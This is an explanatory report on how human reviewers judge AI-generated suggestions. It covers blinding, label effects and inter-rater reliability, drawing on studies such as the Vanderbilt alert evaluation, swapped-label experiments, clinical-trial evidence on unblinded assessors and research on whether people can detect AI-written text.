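# Blinding, reviewer familiarity and inter-rater agreement in human evaluation of machine-generated suggestions

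## How human reviewers judge machine-generated suggestions

In human evaluation, people judge what an artificial intelligence (AI) system has produced, such as a proposed change to a hospital's alerts, a diagnosis, or an idea for a research project. They read and score these proposals, often mixed with proposals that other people wrote. Researchers then average the scores and draw a conclusion about the system. In this report, a *suggestion* is any output being judged, its *source* is the system or person that produced it, and *reviewers* are the people who judge it.

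Human review is slow and expensive, and many tasks don't need it. A computer can mark a program's answers to a multiple-choice exam against a key, for example. But suggestions usually have no key. If the question is which exceptions a hospital should add to a vaccine warning, there are many reasonable answers, in many wordings, including some that nobody has thought of yet. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives this lack of reference answers as a reason researchers still use people to judge long texts, since automatic scores work poorly without them. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) adds that in medicine, even when a test has "correct" answers, matching them does not show whether the advice suits the situation or whether anyone could act on it.

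The main alternative to human review is to have another language model grade the suggestions. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 papers on language generation from 2020 to 2025. The share of papers with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%, while the share with an AI judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. One cause is the volume of text to be judged. *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence* (2026) estimates that four models answering 40 clinical cases produce 1,600 to 2,000 pages, which a human panel could judge only with expertise in three specialties.

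AI judges still need to be checked against human judgment, but only 254 of the 679 papers with an AI judge in the survey by Yang, Feldhus and colleagues made that comparison. After adjusting for year, task and venue, the survey also found that papers with an AI judge were 28% more likely than others to include human evaluation, so it is not clear that AI judges are simply replacing people.

### The parts of an evaluation

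An evaluation starts with a set of suggestions from one or more sources. If there is only one source, there is nothing to compare its scores with. In *Evaluating ChatGPT-4o as a decision support tool in multidisciplinary sarcoma tumor boards* (2025), five specialists rated the model's advice on five invented cancer cases, and the paper described the mean score of 3.76 out of 5 as "moderate effectiveness". That may be right, but the same specialists might have given advice from a human tumour board 3.5 or 4.8, and the model's 3.76 would mean something quite different in each case.

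Reviewers in health care studies are mostly clinicians, and panels are small. Of the 71 studies that Yang, Ko and Woo reviewed, 47 had panels of five or fewer. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) had earlier examined 142 studies in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*. They found a median of two reviewers for systems that support clinical decisions, which they consider a high-risk use. They guess that the number is so low because qualified people are hard to recruit and expensive.

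Reviewers also need criteria. Yang, Ko and Woo reduced the criteria in their 71 studies to accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency, but the studies had used their original labels inconsistently. "Usefulness" meant relevance in some studies and completeness or clarity in others. Five studies gave no definitions.

Reviewers can give their judgements in several forms. On a Likert scale, the reviewer picks a point on a graded range, such as from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". In a side-by-side comparison, the reviewer sees two suggestions and picks the better one. Mei and colleagues checked 284 papers by hand and found yes-or-no judgements in 26%, side-by-side choices in 22%, Likert scales in 22% and plain numerical scores in 21%, with some papers using more than one. A side-by-side choice shows which suggestion a reviewer prefers, but not whether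 either is good. A scale can show how good each one is if the reviewers mean roughly the same thing by a 4.

The final claim is usually broader than the ratings it is based on. For example, five clinicians might agree that particular suggestions contain useful ideas, and the claim becomes that the system can improve alerts.

Two properties decide how much weight such a claim can bear. *Reliability* is how far the ratings would repeat with other reviewers of the same kind: if a second panel of clinicians gave the same suggestions nearly the same scores, the ratings would be reliable. *Validity* is how far the ratings support the claim that somebody draws from them: if the claim is that a change will spare doctors needless alerts, high marks for clear wording are poor support. Ratings can be reliable without being valid, since any number of panels could agree that the wording is clear. (Some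 health researchers use the first word differently. By "reliability" Yang, Ko and Woo mean whether people can trust the AI's answers, which is a property of the answers and not of the ratings.)

### What researchers report

Researchers usually estimate reliability from agreement within a single panel. Common statistics are Fleiss' kappa for categorical judgements and the intraclass correlation (ICC) for numerical scores, but papers often report neither. Mei and colleagues found an agreement figure in 46% of their 284 papers, and in 51% of the papers with more than one reviewer. The median evaluation had three reviewers and 170 items. None of the papers used a power analysis, the standard way to calculate in advance how many items a comparison needs. These counts were lenient, because Mei and colleagues gave a paper credit for any information on a point, however little.

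Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) surveyed more broadly in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, using a language model to extract details of 2,667 human labelling and rating tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. The model extracted no named agreement statistic for 1,103 of the 1,901 tasks from 2022 onwards (58%). This somewhat overstates the gap in reporting, because some of these tasks had only one reviewer and so no agreement to measure. More worryingly, they found that researchers document the judging of model output less fully than the building of datasets, although a paper's central claim often depends on that judging.

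The pattern is similar in health care. Of the 24 studies of AI-written diabetes leaflets and similar material covered in *Assessing the information quality of AI-generated patient educational materials for diabetes* (2026), ten included an agreement statistic. Fourteen either had no blinding or did not mention it. Blinding means keeping reviewers from knowing the source of a suggestion while they judge it. Earlier studies often failed to report it too. Among the 142 studies in the 2024 review by Tam and colleagues, 41 described blinded reviewers, 20 described unblinded ones, and 80 gave no information. Some of those 80 may have had good procedures, but readers cannot tell.

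### Seven medical alerts

*Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* (Liu, Wright and colleagues, 2023) describes its evaluation in enough detail to show all of these parts. The study tested whether ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, could help improve the alerts that appear in a patient's electronic record under certain conditions, such as when a doctor orders a live vaccine for someone with a weakened immune system. Clinicians override or ignore roughly 90% of alerts, with good reason, and having so many poor alerts makes it easier to miss one that matters.

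In an earlier programme, staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center had reviewed its alerts by hand and written down improvements. Liu and colleagues took seven of these alerts, along with 29 suggestions that four physicians and a pharmacist had written for them. Besides the vaccine alert, the set included alerts on nausea after surgery, treatment of bronchiolitis in infants and painkillers in pregnancy. The researchers gave ChatGPT a description of each alert and its current rules and asked whether it needed additional exclusions. Where a rule relied on a list of drugs or diagnoses, they also asked what was missing from the list. ChatGPT produced 36 suggestions.

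The researchers combined the two sets, grouped the suggestions by alert, and randomized their order within each alert. They also reformatted some of the human-written suggestions. Vanderbilt's staff sometimes referred to a stored list of drugs by its code number, which ChatGPT could not have known, so the researchers replaced the code with a plain description such as "immunosuppressant medications". The reviewers knew that the suggestions came from both sources, but not which source had written each one.

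Five specialists in decision support reviewed the suggestions. They were a convenience sample from Vanderbilt and from UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas. For each alert, they saw a description, the full logic and a link to further details. They then rated every suggestion on eight statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and could add comments. The mean scores were as follows.

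| Criterion | Statement, in paraphrase | ChatGPT | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | I understand the suggestion | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Relevance | Its concepts are relevant | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Usefulness | Its concepts would help to improve the alert | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Acceptance | I can accept it without edits | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Workflow | It leads me to recommend a change outside the alert | 1.5 | 1.6 |
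| Redundancy | It repeats logic the alert already has | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Inversion | It has the logic backwards | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Bias | It may contribute to bias | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Overall | Mean of all eight, with the scores for redundancy, inversion and bias reversed | 3.3 | 3.6 |

Only the differences in usefulness, acceptance and the overall score were statistically significant. The overall gap of 0.3 is small partly because the score averages eight criteria, and nearly all the suggestions from both sources got high marks on three of them just by not being redundant, backwards or biased. Most of the gap comes from usefulness and acceptance, which probably matter most to somebody in charge of the alerts. Of ChatGPT's 36 suggestions, 15 averaged 3 or more for usefulness, but only two did for acceptance without edits.

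Nine of the 20 highest-scoring suggestions came from ChatGPT. Because ChatGPT had written 36 of the 65 suggestions, about eleven would be expected in a random selection of 20. Six of the nine also concerned a single alert, the one about live vaccines.

One of those six recommended adding three drugs to the alert's list, but one of the three, "etanerfigut", does not exist. Reviewers pointed this out and guessed that ChatGPT had written it in place of etanercept, a real drug. The suggestion still scored 4.4 for usefulness, but 2.2 for acceptance. Both scores are sensible, because the idea was good but the text was unfit to paste into a hospital's system. The usefulness score alone would give a rather different impression.

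Liu and colleagues set out to assess "noninferiority", which normally means showing that one thing is worse than another by no more than a margin fixed in advance. They specified no margin, and the human suggestions scored higher, so the study does not establish noninferiority. The results better support their more modest conclusion that ChatGPT could supplement human experts.

These results date from 2023, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and had been public for only a few months, so its scores don't indicate what a current system would score. The study's design remains more relevant than the scores. Tam and colleagues, for example, reproduce the usefulness statement as a sample question in their own evaluation framework. The design also leaves some questions open, and these apply equally to evaluations of newer models.

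Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the length and tone of the suggestions may have revealed their source to the reviewers and affected the ratings, but they report no test of whether this happened. ChatGPT's suggestions averaged 134 characters and the human ones 58. ChatGPT tended to write a full sentence with a reason, whereas one human suggestion was just "Pregnant patients". The reviewers knew that both sources were present, so they had good reason to guess which was which.

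It is also unclear what the reviewers already knew about these alerts. Some of them worked at the hospital where the alerts ran and where colleagues had written the human suggestions. The writers and the reviewers were each a group of four physicians and a pharmacist, and the paper does not specify whether anyone belonged to both groups. Some human suggestions relied on local knowledge, such as one that referred to the emergency department's own bronchiolitis panel. ChatGPT had no such knowledge. For example, reviewers liked its idea of excluding patients on immunosuppressive therapy, but noted that someone would first have to work out how to define those patients in the record system. The gap in acceptance may therefore partly reflect familiarity with Vanderbilt's software, which is useful for fixing Vanderbilt's alerts but less relevant to a comparison of medical judgement.

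Liu and colleagues report an ICC of 0.86 and call it good reliability, but this figure describes the average of the whole panel. The same ratings can yield a much lower figure for a single reviewer. *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* (2026) reports an ICC for accuracy of 0.90 for the panel average and 0.65 for a single reviewer. Reviewers can also disagree sharply over particular suggestions even when the panel's ICC is high. In Liu and colleagues' study, ChatGPT proposed that the nausea alert should take account of drugs that may raise the risk, such as certain antidepressants. Two of the five reviewers found this useful, but another thought it potentially misleading because some studies suggest that antidepressants reduce nausea after surgery.

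## What blinding conceals and what it prevents

Blinding can hide which suggestions came from a machine, and it can also hide that a machine was involved at all. Liu and colleagues' reviewers didn't know the source of each suggestion, but they knew that ChatGPT had written some of them. Researchers can hide this too by telling reviewers only that they will be rating a set of proposals. Reviewers who don't suspect a machine have no reason to look for signs of one, or to mark down a dull sentence because it sounds machine-written.

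A study's hypothesis is also worth hiding from reviewers. If they learn that the research team hopes to show that a chatbot can match physicians, they may lean towards that result or against it, even when the suggestions have no labels. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, took a similar precaution within their own team. They needed to score how much personal judgement each trial's outcome required, and a scorer who knew that a trial's results were badly biased might well have scored its outcome as more subjective. So the team blanked out the text, tables and graphs that showed how the blinded and unblinded results compared, and gave most of the scoring to two authors at another site. These scorers still knew which trial they were reading.

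Researchers can also keep reviewers from seeing one another's ratings, which makes the ratings independent. Otherwise, one confident reviewer can sway the others, and five ratings then provide little more information than one.

Blinding is easily confused with independent rating and with anonymity, which hides a person's identity. If a form labels each suggestion "physician" or "AI", gives no names, and goes to each reviewer separately, the physicians are anonymous and the ratings are independent, but the reviewers are not blinded. A panel that discusses unlabelled suggestions and agrees on a score for each is blinded, as long as the style doesn't reveal the source, but its members' ratings are not independent.

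Who is blinded also matters. Clinical researchers have long described trials as "double blind", but Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) call the term ambiguous in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*. They instead recorded separately whether patients, care staff and outcome assessors knew the treatment. Evaluations of AI have the same problem on a smaller scale. The person who runs the rating session or analyses the scores may know the sources even when the reviewers don't, so describing an evaluation only as "blinded" leaves it unclear who knew.

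### How a label distorts a comparison

The main reason for blinding is the *label effect*: the change in a rating that comes from what a reviewer hears about the source, with the suggestion itself unchanged. A label effect doesn't always spoil a comparison. If reviewers took 0.3 points off everything as soon as they learned where it came from, both averages would be too low, but the gap between them would be right. The trouble starts when the machine's label and the human label move ratings by different amounts:

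measured gap = gap between the unlabelled ratings + gap between the label effects

Suppose reviewers without labels would give a chatbot's suggestions and some physicians' suggestions 3.5 out of 5 each. With labels, the chatbot's score falls by 0.3 and the physicians' rises by 0.1, so the study reports a 0.4-point lead for the physicians. Adding reviewers doesn't help, because the new ones share the same bias and the average becomes a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

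A statistician can't correct for this afterwards either. If all the ratings have correct labels, a gap of 0.4 could come entirely from quality, entirely from the label or from any mixture of the two. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* likewise says that once knowledge of the treatment has biased a medical trial, no analysis can reliably correct for it.

The sum above is a simplification, since the label effect probably varies between suggestions. An AI label might do little harm to a proposal that a reviewer can check in seconds, but a lot to one they have to take on trust.

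### An experiment with swapped labels

Researchers can measure a label effect by showing people the same text with different labels. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, did this with three writing tasks. They had AI models rephrase Wikipedia introductions to make them more readable, summarise news articles, and argue for positions on controversial topics. They paired each AI text with a human-written one for the same item. Each task had 200 items and used three models (GPT-4o, Claude 2 and a small version of Llama 3.1), which made 600 pairs.

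The reviewers were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Three workers judged each pair and chose the text that was more readable, gave the most relevant information clearly, or better supported the argument. Some workers saw the texts marked only "1" and "2", others saw the correct labels, "Human Generated" and "AI Generated", and a third group saw these labels swapped without knowing it. No worker could take part in more than one version of the same task. The workers made 16,200 choices in all, and the table gives the share that went to the text a person actually wrote.

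| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasion | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Without labels, the workers slightly preferred the AI's texts in all three tasks. With correct labels, the human texts gained about 15 percentage points and took a clear lead. With swapped labels, the workers chose the AI's text, which they had been told was human, 68% to 77% of the time. The texts were the same throughout, so the difference of 32 to 37 points between the last two columns is due to the labels.

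The average of those two columns is also close to the unlabelled result. For example, it is 48.2% against 48.8% for rephrasing and 42.2% against 45.0% for summaries. This is roughly what the simple sum predicts, with the human label raising the result about as much as the AI label lowers it.

So the labels affected these reviewers' preferences by much more than the difference in quality that a comparison is meant to detect. A study of summaries that used only correct labels would have found that readers preferred the human-written ones by 61% to 39%, even though readers without labels preferred the AI's by 55% to 45%.

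The exact size of the label effect may not hold in other settings. The workers earned 42 to 60 cents a task and typically took three or four minutes, including in the persuasion task, where they had two texts of well over 200 words each to read. People who read quickly, with little at stake, may use a label as a shortcut. A side-by-side choice also can't show whether the AI label hurt one text or the human label helped the other, although either would shift the comparison in the same direction.

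Workers in the unlabelled condition were also only partly blinded. Before choosing, they had to guess which text was more likely to be written by a human, so they knew that one of the two came from AI and had just formed an opinion about which. Some may then have favoured the text they thought was human-written, so the unlabelled percentages may include a label effect from the workers' own guesses.

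Labelling a text as AI-written can raise or lower its ratings. Hadan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Great AI Witch Hunt*, cite earlier experiments that found both effects. In some, people rated AI-written content as inaccurate whether or not it was true. In others, people followed advice more readily when it came from an algorithm, or found articles by AI more credible. Either effect can bias a comparison, so researchers can't assume that an unblinded result in favour of AI understates its advantage.

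Hadan and colleagues showed six abstracts to each of 17 people who had reviewed papers for leading conferences on human-computer interaction. Some abstracts were the human-written originals, and Google's Gemini had paraphrased or generated the others. The reviewers struggled to tell them apart, and their judgements were broadly consistent across the versions.

From this, Hadan and colleagues conclude that "responsible and transparent" use of AI need not hurt reviewers' opinion of a manuscript. The study doesn't really support the word "transparent", because the reviewers didn't know which abstracts involved AI. Their ratings can't show what they would have thought if the authors had disclosed it. Testing that would require giving experts the same abstract with different labels, as Zhu and colleagues did with online workers. Experts' ratings might shift less than the workers' did, because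 experts can judge the content for themselves, or more, because they have firmer opinions about AI.

### Blinded and unblinded assessors in clinical trials

Medicine has much more evidence on whether expertise protects people from this kind of bias. In a clinical trial, assessors decide how each patient has fared, for instance whether a wound has healed. An assessor who knows that the patient had the new treatment is in much the same position as a reviewer who knows that a suggestion came from an AI system. (Trials often blind patients and care staff too, but largely for other reasons, such as to stop staff from treating the two groups differently.)

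Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which both blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome. They measured the treatment's effect with an odds ratio, which is the odds of failure with the treatment divided by the odds of failure without it, so a lower number means a greater benefit. For each trial, they divided the unblinded assessors' odds ratio by the blinded assessors' odds ratio. A result of 1 would mean that knowing the treatment made no difference on average. The pooled result was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so the unblinded assessors' odds ratios were 36% lower on average, which exaggerated the benefit.

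The failure counts show how this happened. In the control groups, the unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures than the blinded ones (563 against 686). In the treated groups, they recorded 35% fewer (421 against 649). If they had been equally lenient towards both groups, most of the effect would have cancelled out, but they were about twice as lenient towards patients who had received the experimental treatment. This is the same unequal label effect as in the sum above.

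A few changed judgements were enough to produce the bias. In the 12 trials with suitable data, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients. Across the trials, reclassifying a median of 3% of patients would have removed the difference between the blinded and unblinded estimates.

An invented example shows how so few patients can matter. Suppose a trial has 100 treated patients and 100 controls, and a blinded assessor counts 40 failures among the treated and 50 among the controls. The odds ratio is 40/60 divided by 50/50, or 0.67. An unblinded assessor counts six of the 40 treated failures as successes and agrees about everyone else, so the odds ratio becomes 34/66 divided by 50/50, or 0.52. The two assessors agree on 97% of the patients, yet the unblinded odds ratio is 23% lower because all six disagreements favor the treatment. For the same reason, high agreement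 between blinded and unblinded reviewers doesn't rule out a label effect.

Later reviews mostly support this result for subjective outcomes, which depend on an assessor's judgement. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reports that unblinded assessors also exaggerated benefits on numerical scales, by 0.23 standard deviations. *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024) surveys 41 studies of how trial design affects results. It gives a ratio of 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) for unblinded assessment of subjective outcomes and rates the certainty of this evidence as high.

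The main contrary result comes from MetaBLIND, a study by Moustgaard and colleagues. It used 46 meta-analyses, each pooling several trials of the same kind of treatment, to compare trials that had blinded their assessors with trials that hadn't. Across 397 trials with subjective outcomes, the ratio was 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18), or almost no average difference. The study also found no clear sign that the bias grew as outcomes became more subjective. Moustgaard and colleagues write that they had not expected this.

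When a blinded and an unblinded assessor judge the same patients in the same trial, the treatment, patients and outcome are the same, so the most obvious remaining difference is what the assessors know. Hróbjartsson and colleagues checked for five other differences, such as a delay between the two assessments or nurses doing one and physicians the other. No trial was free of all five, but the results did not clearly depend on them.

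Far more varies in a comparison between trials. In MetaBLIND, trials with blinded assessors had three times the odds of also having properly concealed which treatment the next patient would get. Such differences should mostly make blinding look more important than it is, because trials without blinding tend to have other faults that also inflate benefits. They are therefore unlikely to explain why MetaBLIND found no effect of blinding.

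Moustgaard and colleagues suggest several reasons why their comparison could have missed a real bias. Trials that accept a broad range of patients and exert little control over how they take the treatment may be less likely to use blinding and may also find smaller benefits, which would offset exaggeration by unblinded assessors. Some assessors in "blinded" trials may have worked out which treatment patients received, and the research team may have misclassified some trials. The comparison also excludes medical fields where everyone considers blinding essential, because they have no unblinded trials.

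Comparisons within a trial are also limited, because few trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors, and those that do may not be typical. The difference between the two methods is also less consistent than people sometimes suggest. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled 47 studies and reports that blinding had larger effects within trials than between them. But its figures for assessor blinding and yes-or-no outcomes are 0.86 within trials and 0.82 between trials, so on that measure the bias within trials was, if anything, slightly smaller.

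Some comparisons within trials have found very little bias. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (Funada, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared tumour assessments by local doctors, who knew which drug each patient was getting, with those by central reviewers, most of whom were blinded. The local doctors exaggerated the drugs' effect on the time before progression by about 5% (a ratio of 0.95, from 0.91 to 0.98), but didn't exaggerate the effect on the share of patients whose tumours responded. One possible reason for the small difference is that cancer trials use detailed published criteria for measuring tumours, which leave less room for assessors' hopes to influence the result. Another is selective reporting, since many trials that used both kinds of assessor published only one set of results.

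The evidence suggests that expertise doesn't reliably prevent the bias, and that its size varies widely with the task. Most ratings of AI suggestions are probably among the more vulnerable, because "This would help to improve the alert" is closer to a judgement of how well a patient is functioning than to a measurement of a tumour's width. However, the size and direction of the medical estimates don't carry over to these ratings. Assessors in trials tend to favour the new treatment, whereas Zhu and colleagues' workers favoured the human text.

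Moustgaard and colleagues recommend that trials keep using blinding where they can, despite their own result. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* reviewed 52 trials and found that 44 reported blinded assessors, including all 18 that relied on an assessor's ratings. Blinding is often easier for evaluators of AI than for these trial teams, because a written suggestion can at least be shown without a label, while a patient may accidentally reveal which therapy they received.

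### When people know they are reading a machine

In real use, people usually know they are dealing with an AI system. The staff in charge of a hospital's alerts, for example, would know that a chatbot had proposed a change. If that knowledge leads them to reject good proposals, blind ratings overstate what the hospital will gain. This is a reasonable objection to blinding, but it applies to only some of the claims researchers make.

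To test whether suggestions are good, or better than those of human experts, a study should hide their source from reviewers. To test whether staff will accept the suggestions or act on them, it should tell reviewers whatever the staff will know, because reviewers' reaction to the label is part of what the study is trying to measure. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison of summaries, readers slightly preferred the AI's when the summaries were unlabelled but mostly chose the human ones when they were labelled. A publisher would need the unlabelled result to decide which summaries are clearer, and the labelled result to decide whether to print "AI Generated" above them.

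A stronger version of the objection is that the source is useful evidence. A reviewer who knows that chatbots sometimes invent drug names will check the names more carefully, and a reviewer who can't verify a claim is right to consider where it came from. This is sensible when deciding whether to use a suggestion, but it is circular in an evaluation. The ratings are meant to measure how far the system deserves trust, and they can't do that if reviewers have already adjusted them for how far they trust it. It would be better to ask every reviewer to check the drug names in every suggestion, whoever wrote it.

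*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes an openly labelled experiment at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference where volunteer researchers review submitted papers. For the 2025 meeting, an AI system read reviews and sent the reviewers private feedback on how to improve them, for example by making a vague criticism more specific. The organisers randomly assigned reviews to receive this feedback or none, and more than 20,000 received it. The organisers told reviewers that a language model had written the feedback and that reviewers could ignore it.

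Here the reviewers judge the AI's suggestions by revising their reviews or leaving them unchanged. The organisers wanted to know whether such a tool would improve reviews at a real conference, where reviewers would have to know that the advice came from an AI. Hiding the source would have tested the tool under conditions in which nobody planned to use it.

*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers in the experiment revised about a quarter of the reviews, and that the revised ones were clearer and more informative. Chen and colleagues also surveyed 51 of the reviewers, who rated the feedback 4.5 for relevance and 3.9 for constructiveness on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral. Of those surveyed, 57% said they had revised a review, more than twice the share in the experiment. The survey recruited volunteers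 through mailing lists, social media and flyers at the conference, so it may have attracted people who had engaged with the tool. More experienced reviewers were somewhat less likely to have made changes.

One participant thought that AI could offer only general suggestions because such systems "cannot actually understand the details". This is partly a judgement of the source, and the participant might have judged the same advice differently if it had come from a colleague. Blinding is meant to keep such judgements out of an evaluation. At ICLR, however, the judgement was a legitimate part of the result, since a future reviewer with the same opinion would also ignore the tool.

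In the ICLR example that Chen and colleagues reproduce, the notice labelled the feedback as AI-generated but came from an associate program chair, one of the conference's organisers. Some reviewers may have taken the advice more seriously because an organiser sent it. The experiment compared feedback with no feedback, so it measured the combined effect of the advice, the AI label and the official sender. That is enough to decide whether to run the same tool in the same way again. To learn how much of the effect came from the advice itself, the organisers would have needed another group of reviewers who received the same advice under a different label.

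## Whether reviewers can tell the source anyway

Reviewers may still recognise where a suggestion came from after its label is removed. Someone who writes with a chatbot every day may recognise its prose within a sentence or two, which tells them about as much as the label would. Reviewers can also guess wrongly. If a physician decides that a colleague's clumsy suggestion came from a machine, any effect a machine label has on ratings will apply to the colleague's suggestion.

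For this reason, some researchers now describe their blinding more cautiously. *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia* (2026) compared three chatbots' answers to 40 questions about a childhood bleeding disorder. The researchers replaced the models' names with letters and called this "model-name blinding rather than complete style blinding", because style, length, formatting or recurring phrases could still reveal the model. The lettering made this slightly worse, because answer A came from the same model every time and a reviewer who recognised it once could recognise it for all 40 questions. Shuffling the letters for each question would have reduced this risk with almost no effort.

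*The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (2026), a checklist for judging bias in studies of medical language models, recommends that researchers also check whether their blinding worked, for example by asking reviewers if they could identify the AI's answer.

### What gives a source away

Length is the easiest sign to notice. ChatGPT's suggestions for the Vanderbilt alerts, for example, were more than twice as long as the human ones. Headings and bullet points in a short answer also make a chatbot stand out among physicians who type plain text. A list of numbered references can also reveal the source when nobody else gave any, as can a reference to a paper that doesn't exist or, with some models, the model's own name in the text.

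People give themselves away too, with typing errors, abbreviations and local knowledge, such as the drug-list codes that Liu and colleagues took out.

The content is harder to disguise. Moore, Magnante and colleagues (2024), in *Doctor AI?*, had three neuropsychologists and ChatGPT answer five questions that older patients and their families often ask. They told ChatGPT to match the clinicians' average word count. A fourth clinician, who didn't know the sources, still identified the AI's answer for four of the five questions. Random guessing among the four answers to each question would do that well less than 2% of the time. The clinician said that one of the AI's answers seemed to contain "internet information", another was a little too general, and a third relied on online resources that patients might struggle to use.

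That example involved one rater and an old model (GPT-3.5), so it is only an illustration. The same clinician gave the AI the highest average score (4.6 out of 5, against 3.9 to 4.3 for the three people), so recognising a machine doesn't always mean marking it down.

### Frequent users and everyone else

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) provides the best evidence that some people can reliably spot AI writing. The study used 300 English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, in five batches of 60. Half of each batch came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*. A language model wrote a counterpart to each of these, using the same title and subtitle and about the same length. Freelancers read the articles in random order, without knowing about the pairing. They labelled each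 one human or AI, highlighted their clues, and explained their answer in a paragraph. They received no feedback on their answers.

In the first batch, four of the readers either didn't use language models or didn't use them for writing. They caught 56.7% of the AI articles but also labeled about half of the human ones as AI, which is close to guessing. Even so, their confidence averaged 4.0 on a five-point scale. A fifth reader, who edited AI text daily, labeled nearly every article correctly. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar experience, and all four did about as well. Together, these five frequent users caught 92.7% of the AI articles in the batch and mislabeled fewer than 5% of the human ones.

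Only the frequent users went on to the other four batches, which used different models or tried to hide the AI's style.

| Batch | AI articles caught by majority vote of five | Range among the five readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 87% to 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 80% to 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 87% to 100% |
| o1-pro | 97% | 17% to 100% |
| o1-pro, told how to evade detection | 100% | 0% to 100% |

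The readers' majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles, an AI article it labeled human. For the last batch, Russell and colleagues paid the readers to list the clues they looked for, then gave o1-pro the resulting guidebook and told it to avoid those clues. The readers were less confident about these articles, but four of the five still caught at least 87% of the AI ones.

The fifth reader caught none. This person had begun to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used plenty of both. For an evaluation, the individual results matter more than the majority vote, because each reviewer rates suggestions according to their own belief about the source. Across all 300 articles, the average frequent user caught 87% of the AI ones and wrongly flagged about 6% of the rest.

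Word choice was the most common clue, mentioned in 53% of the explanations, followed by sentence structure (36%), grammar and punctuation (25%), originality (24%) and the sound of quotations (22%). Non-users used some of the same clues but misinterpreted them. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI, for example, while frequent users knew which particular words the models overused. Non-users also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the reverse was true.

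Ramos (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, a systematic review of 30 studies of text, images and voices published in 2025 and 2026. In 17 of them, with 2,285 participants, the researchers explicitly doubted that people could beat chance. In six, with 916 participants, they concluded that people could. Those who failed include Zhu and colleagues' online workers, whose choices changed so much with the labels, and many specialists, such as 45 mental health clinicians who couldn't tell an AI's advice from an expert's. In the other seven studies, the researchers stated no clear conclusion, but some of the results were also close to chance. In two of these, 17 readers of medical school applications were 56% accurate at telling whether a person or an AI had written a personal statement, and 20 oral surgeons were 54% accurate on full-length manuscripts from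 their own field.

Much of this conflict probably arises because the studies had different kinds of readers. Surgeons and admissions staff know their subject, but that doesn't teach them which words a chatbot overuses. Ramos describes participants mostly by profession, age or language, not by how much they write with AI, so the review can't test this explanation directly. But the non-users in Russell and colleagues' first batch did about as badly as most of the people in Ramos's studies, on the same articles that frequent users got right.

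The kind of text matters too. Ramos's studies include multiple-choice questions, spine scan reports and research abstracts, which people also write to a formula. A magazine article leaves more room for jokes, invented quotations and repeated names for experts. At least one of the names Emily and Sarah appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles. Genre can't be the whole explanation, though. In one of Ramos's studies, two raters of applicants to a physical therapy programme spotted AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, while eight spine surgeons couldn't spot them among statements for their own fellowship. The raters may have differed in experience, or one set of AI statements may have been easier to spot.

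A third reason is statistical. Ramos calculated each study's confidence interval from the number of raters, not the number of judgements. This avoids treating a hundred judgements by one person as if they came from a hundred people, but it makes the intervals too wide. Two raters with perfect scores would get an interval from 34% to 100%, which includes chance. Russell and colleagues' study isn't among the 30, but by the same method its five frequent users, who made 1,500 judgements with about 91% accuracy, would get an interval from 47% to 99%. In this analysis, a large sample of ordinary readers can therefore count as clear evidence but a small panel of excellent detectors can't.

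So it is fair to say that the average reader can't tell the source, but this is a poor guide to whether a particular panel can. Panels may also be getting better at it as more professionals write with AI, though use alone may not be enough. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts and asked which one a person had written. Those who learned after each pair whether they were right became more accurate. Those who got no feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident. Reviewers in an evaluation get no such feedback either, so their confidence about a source is weak evidence that they are right.

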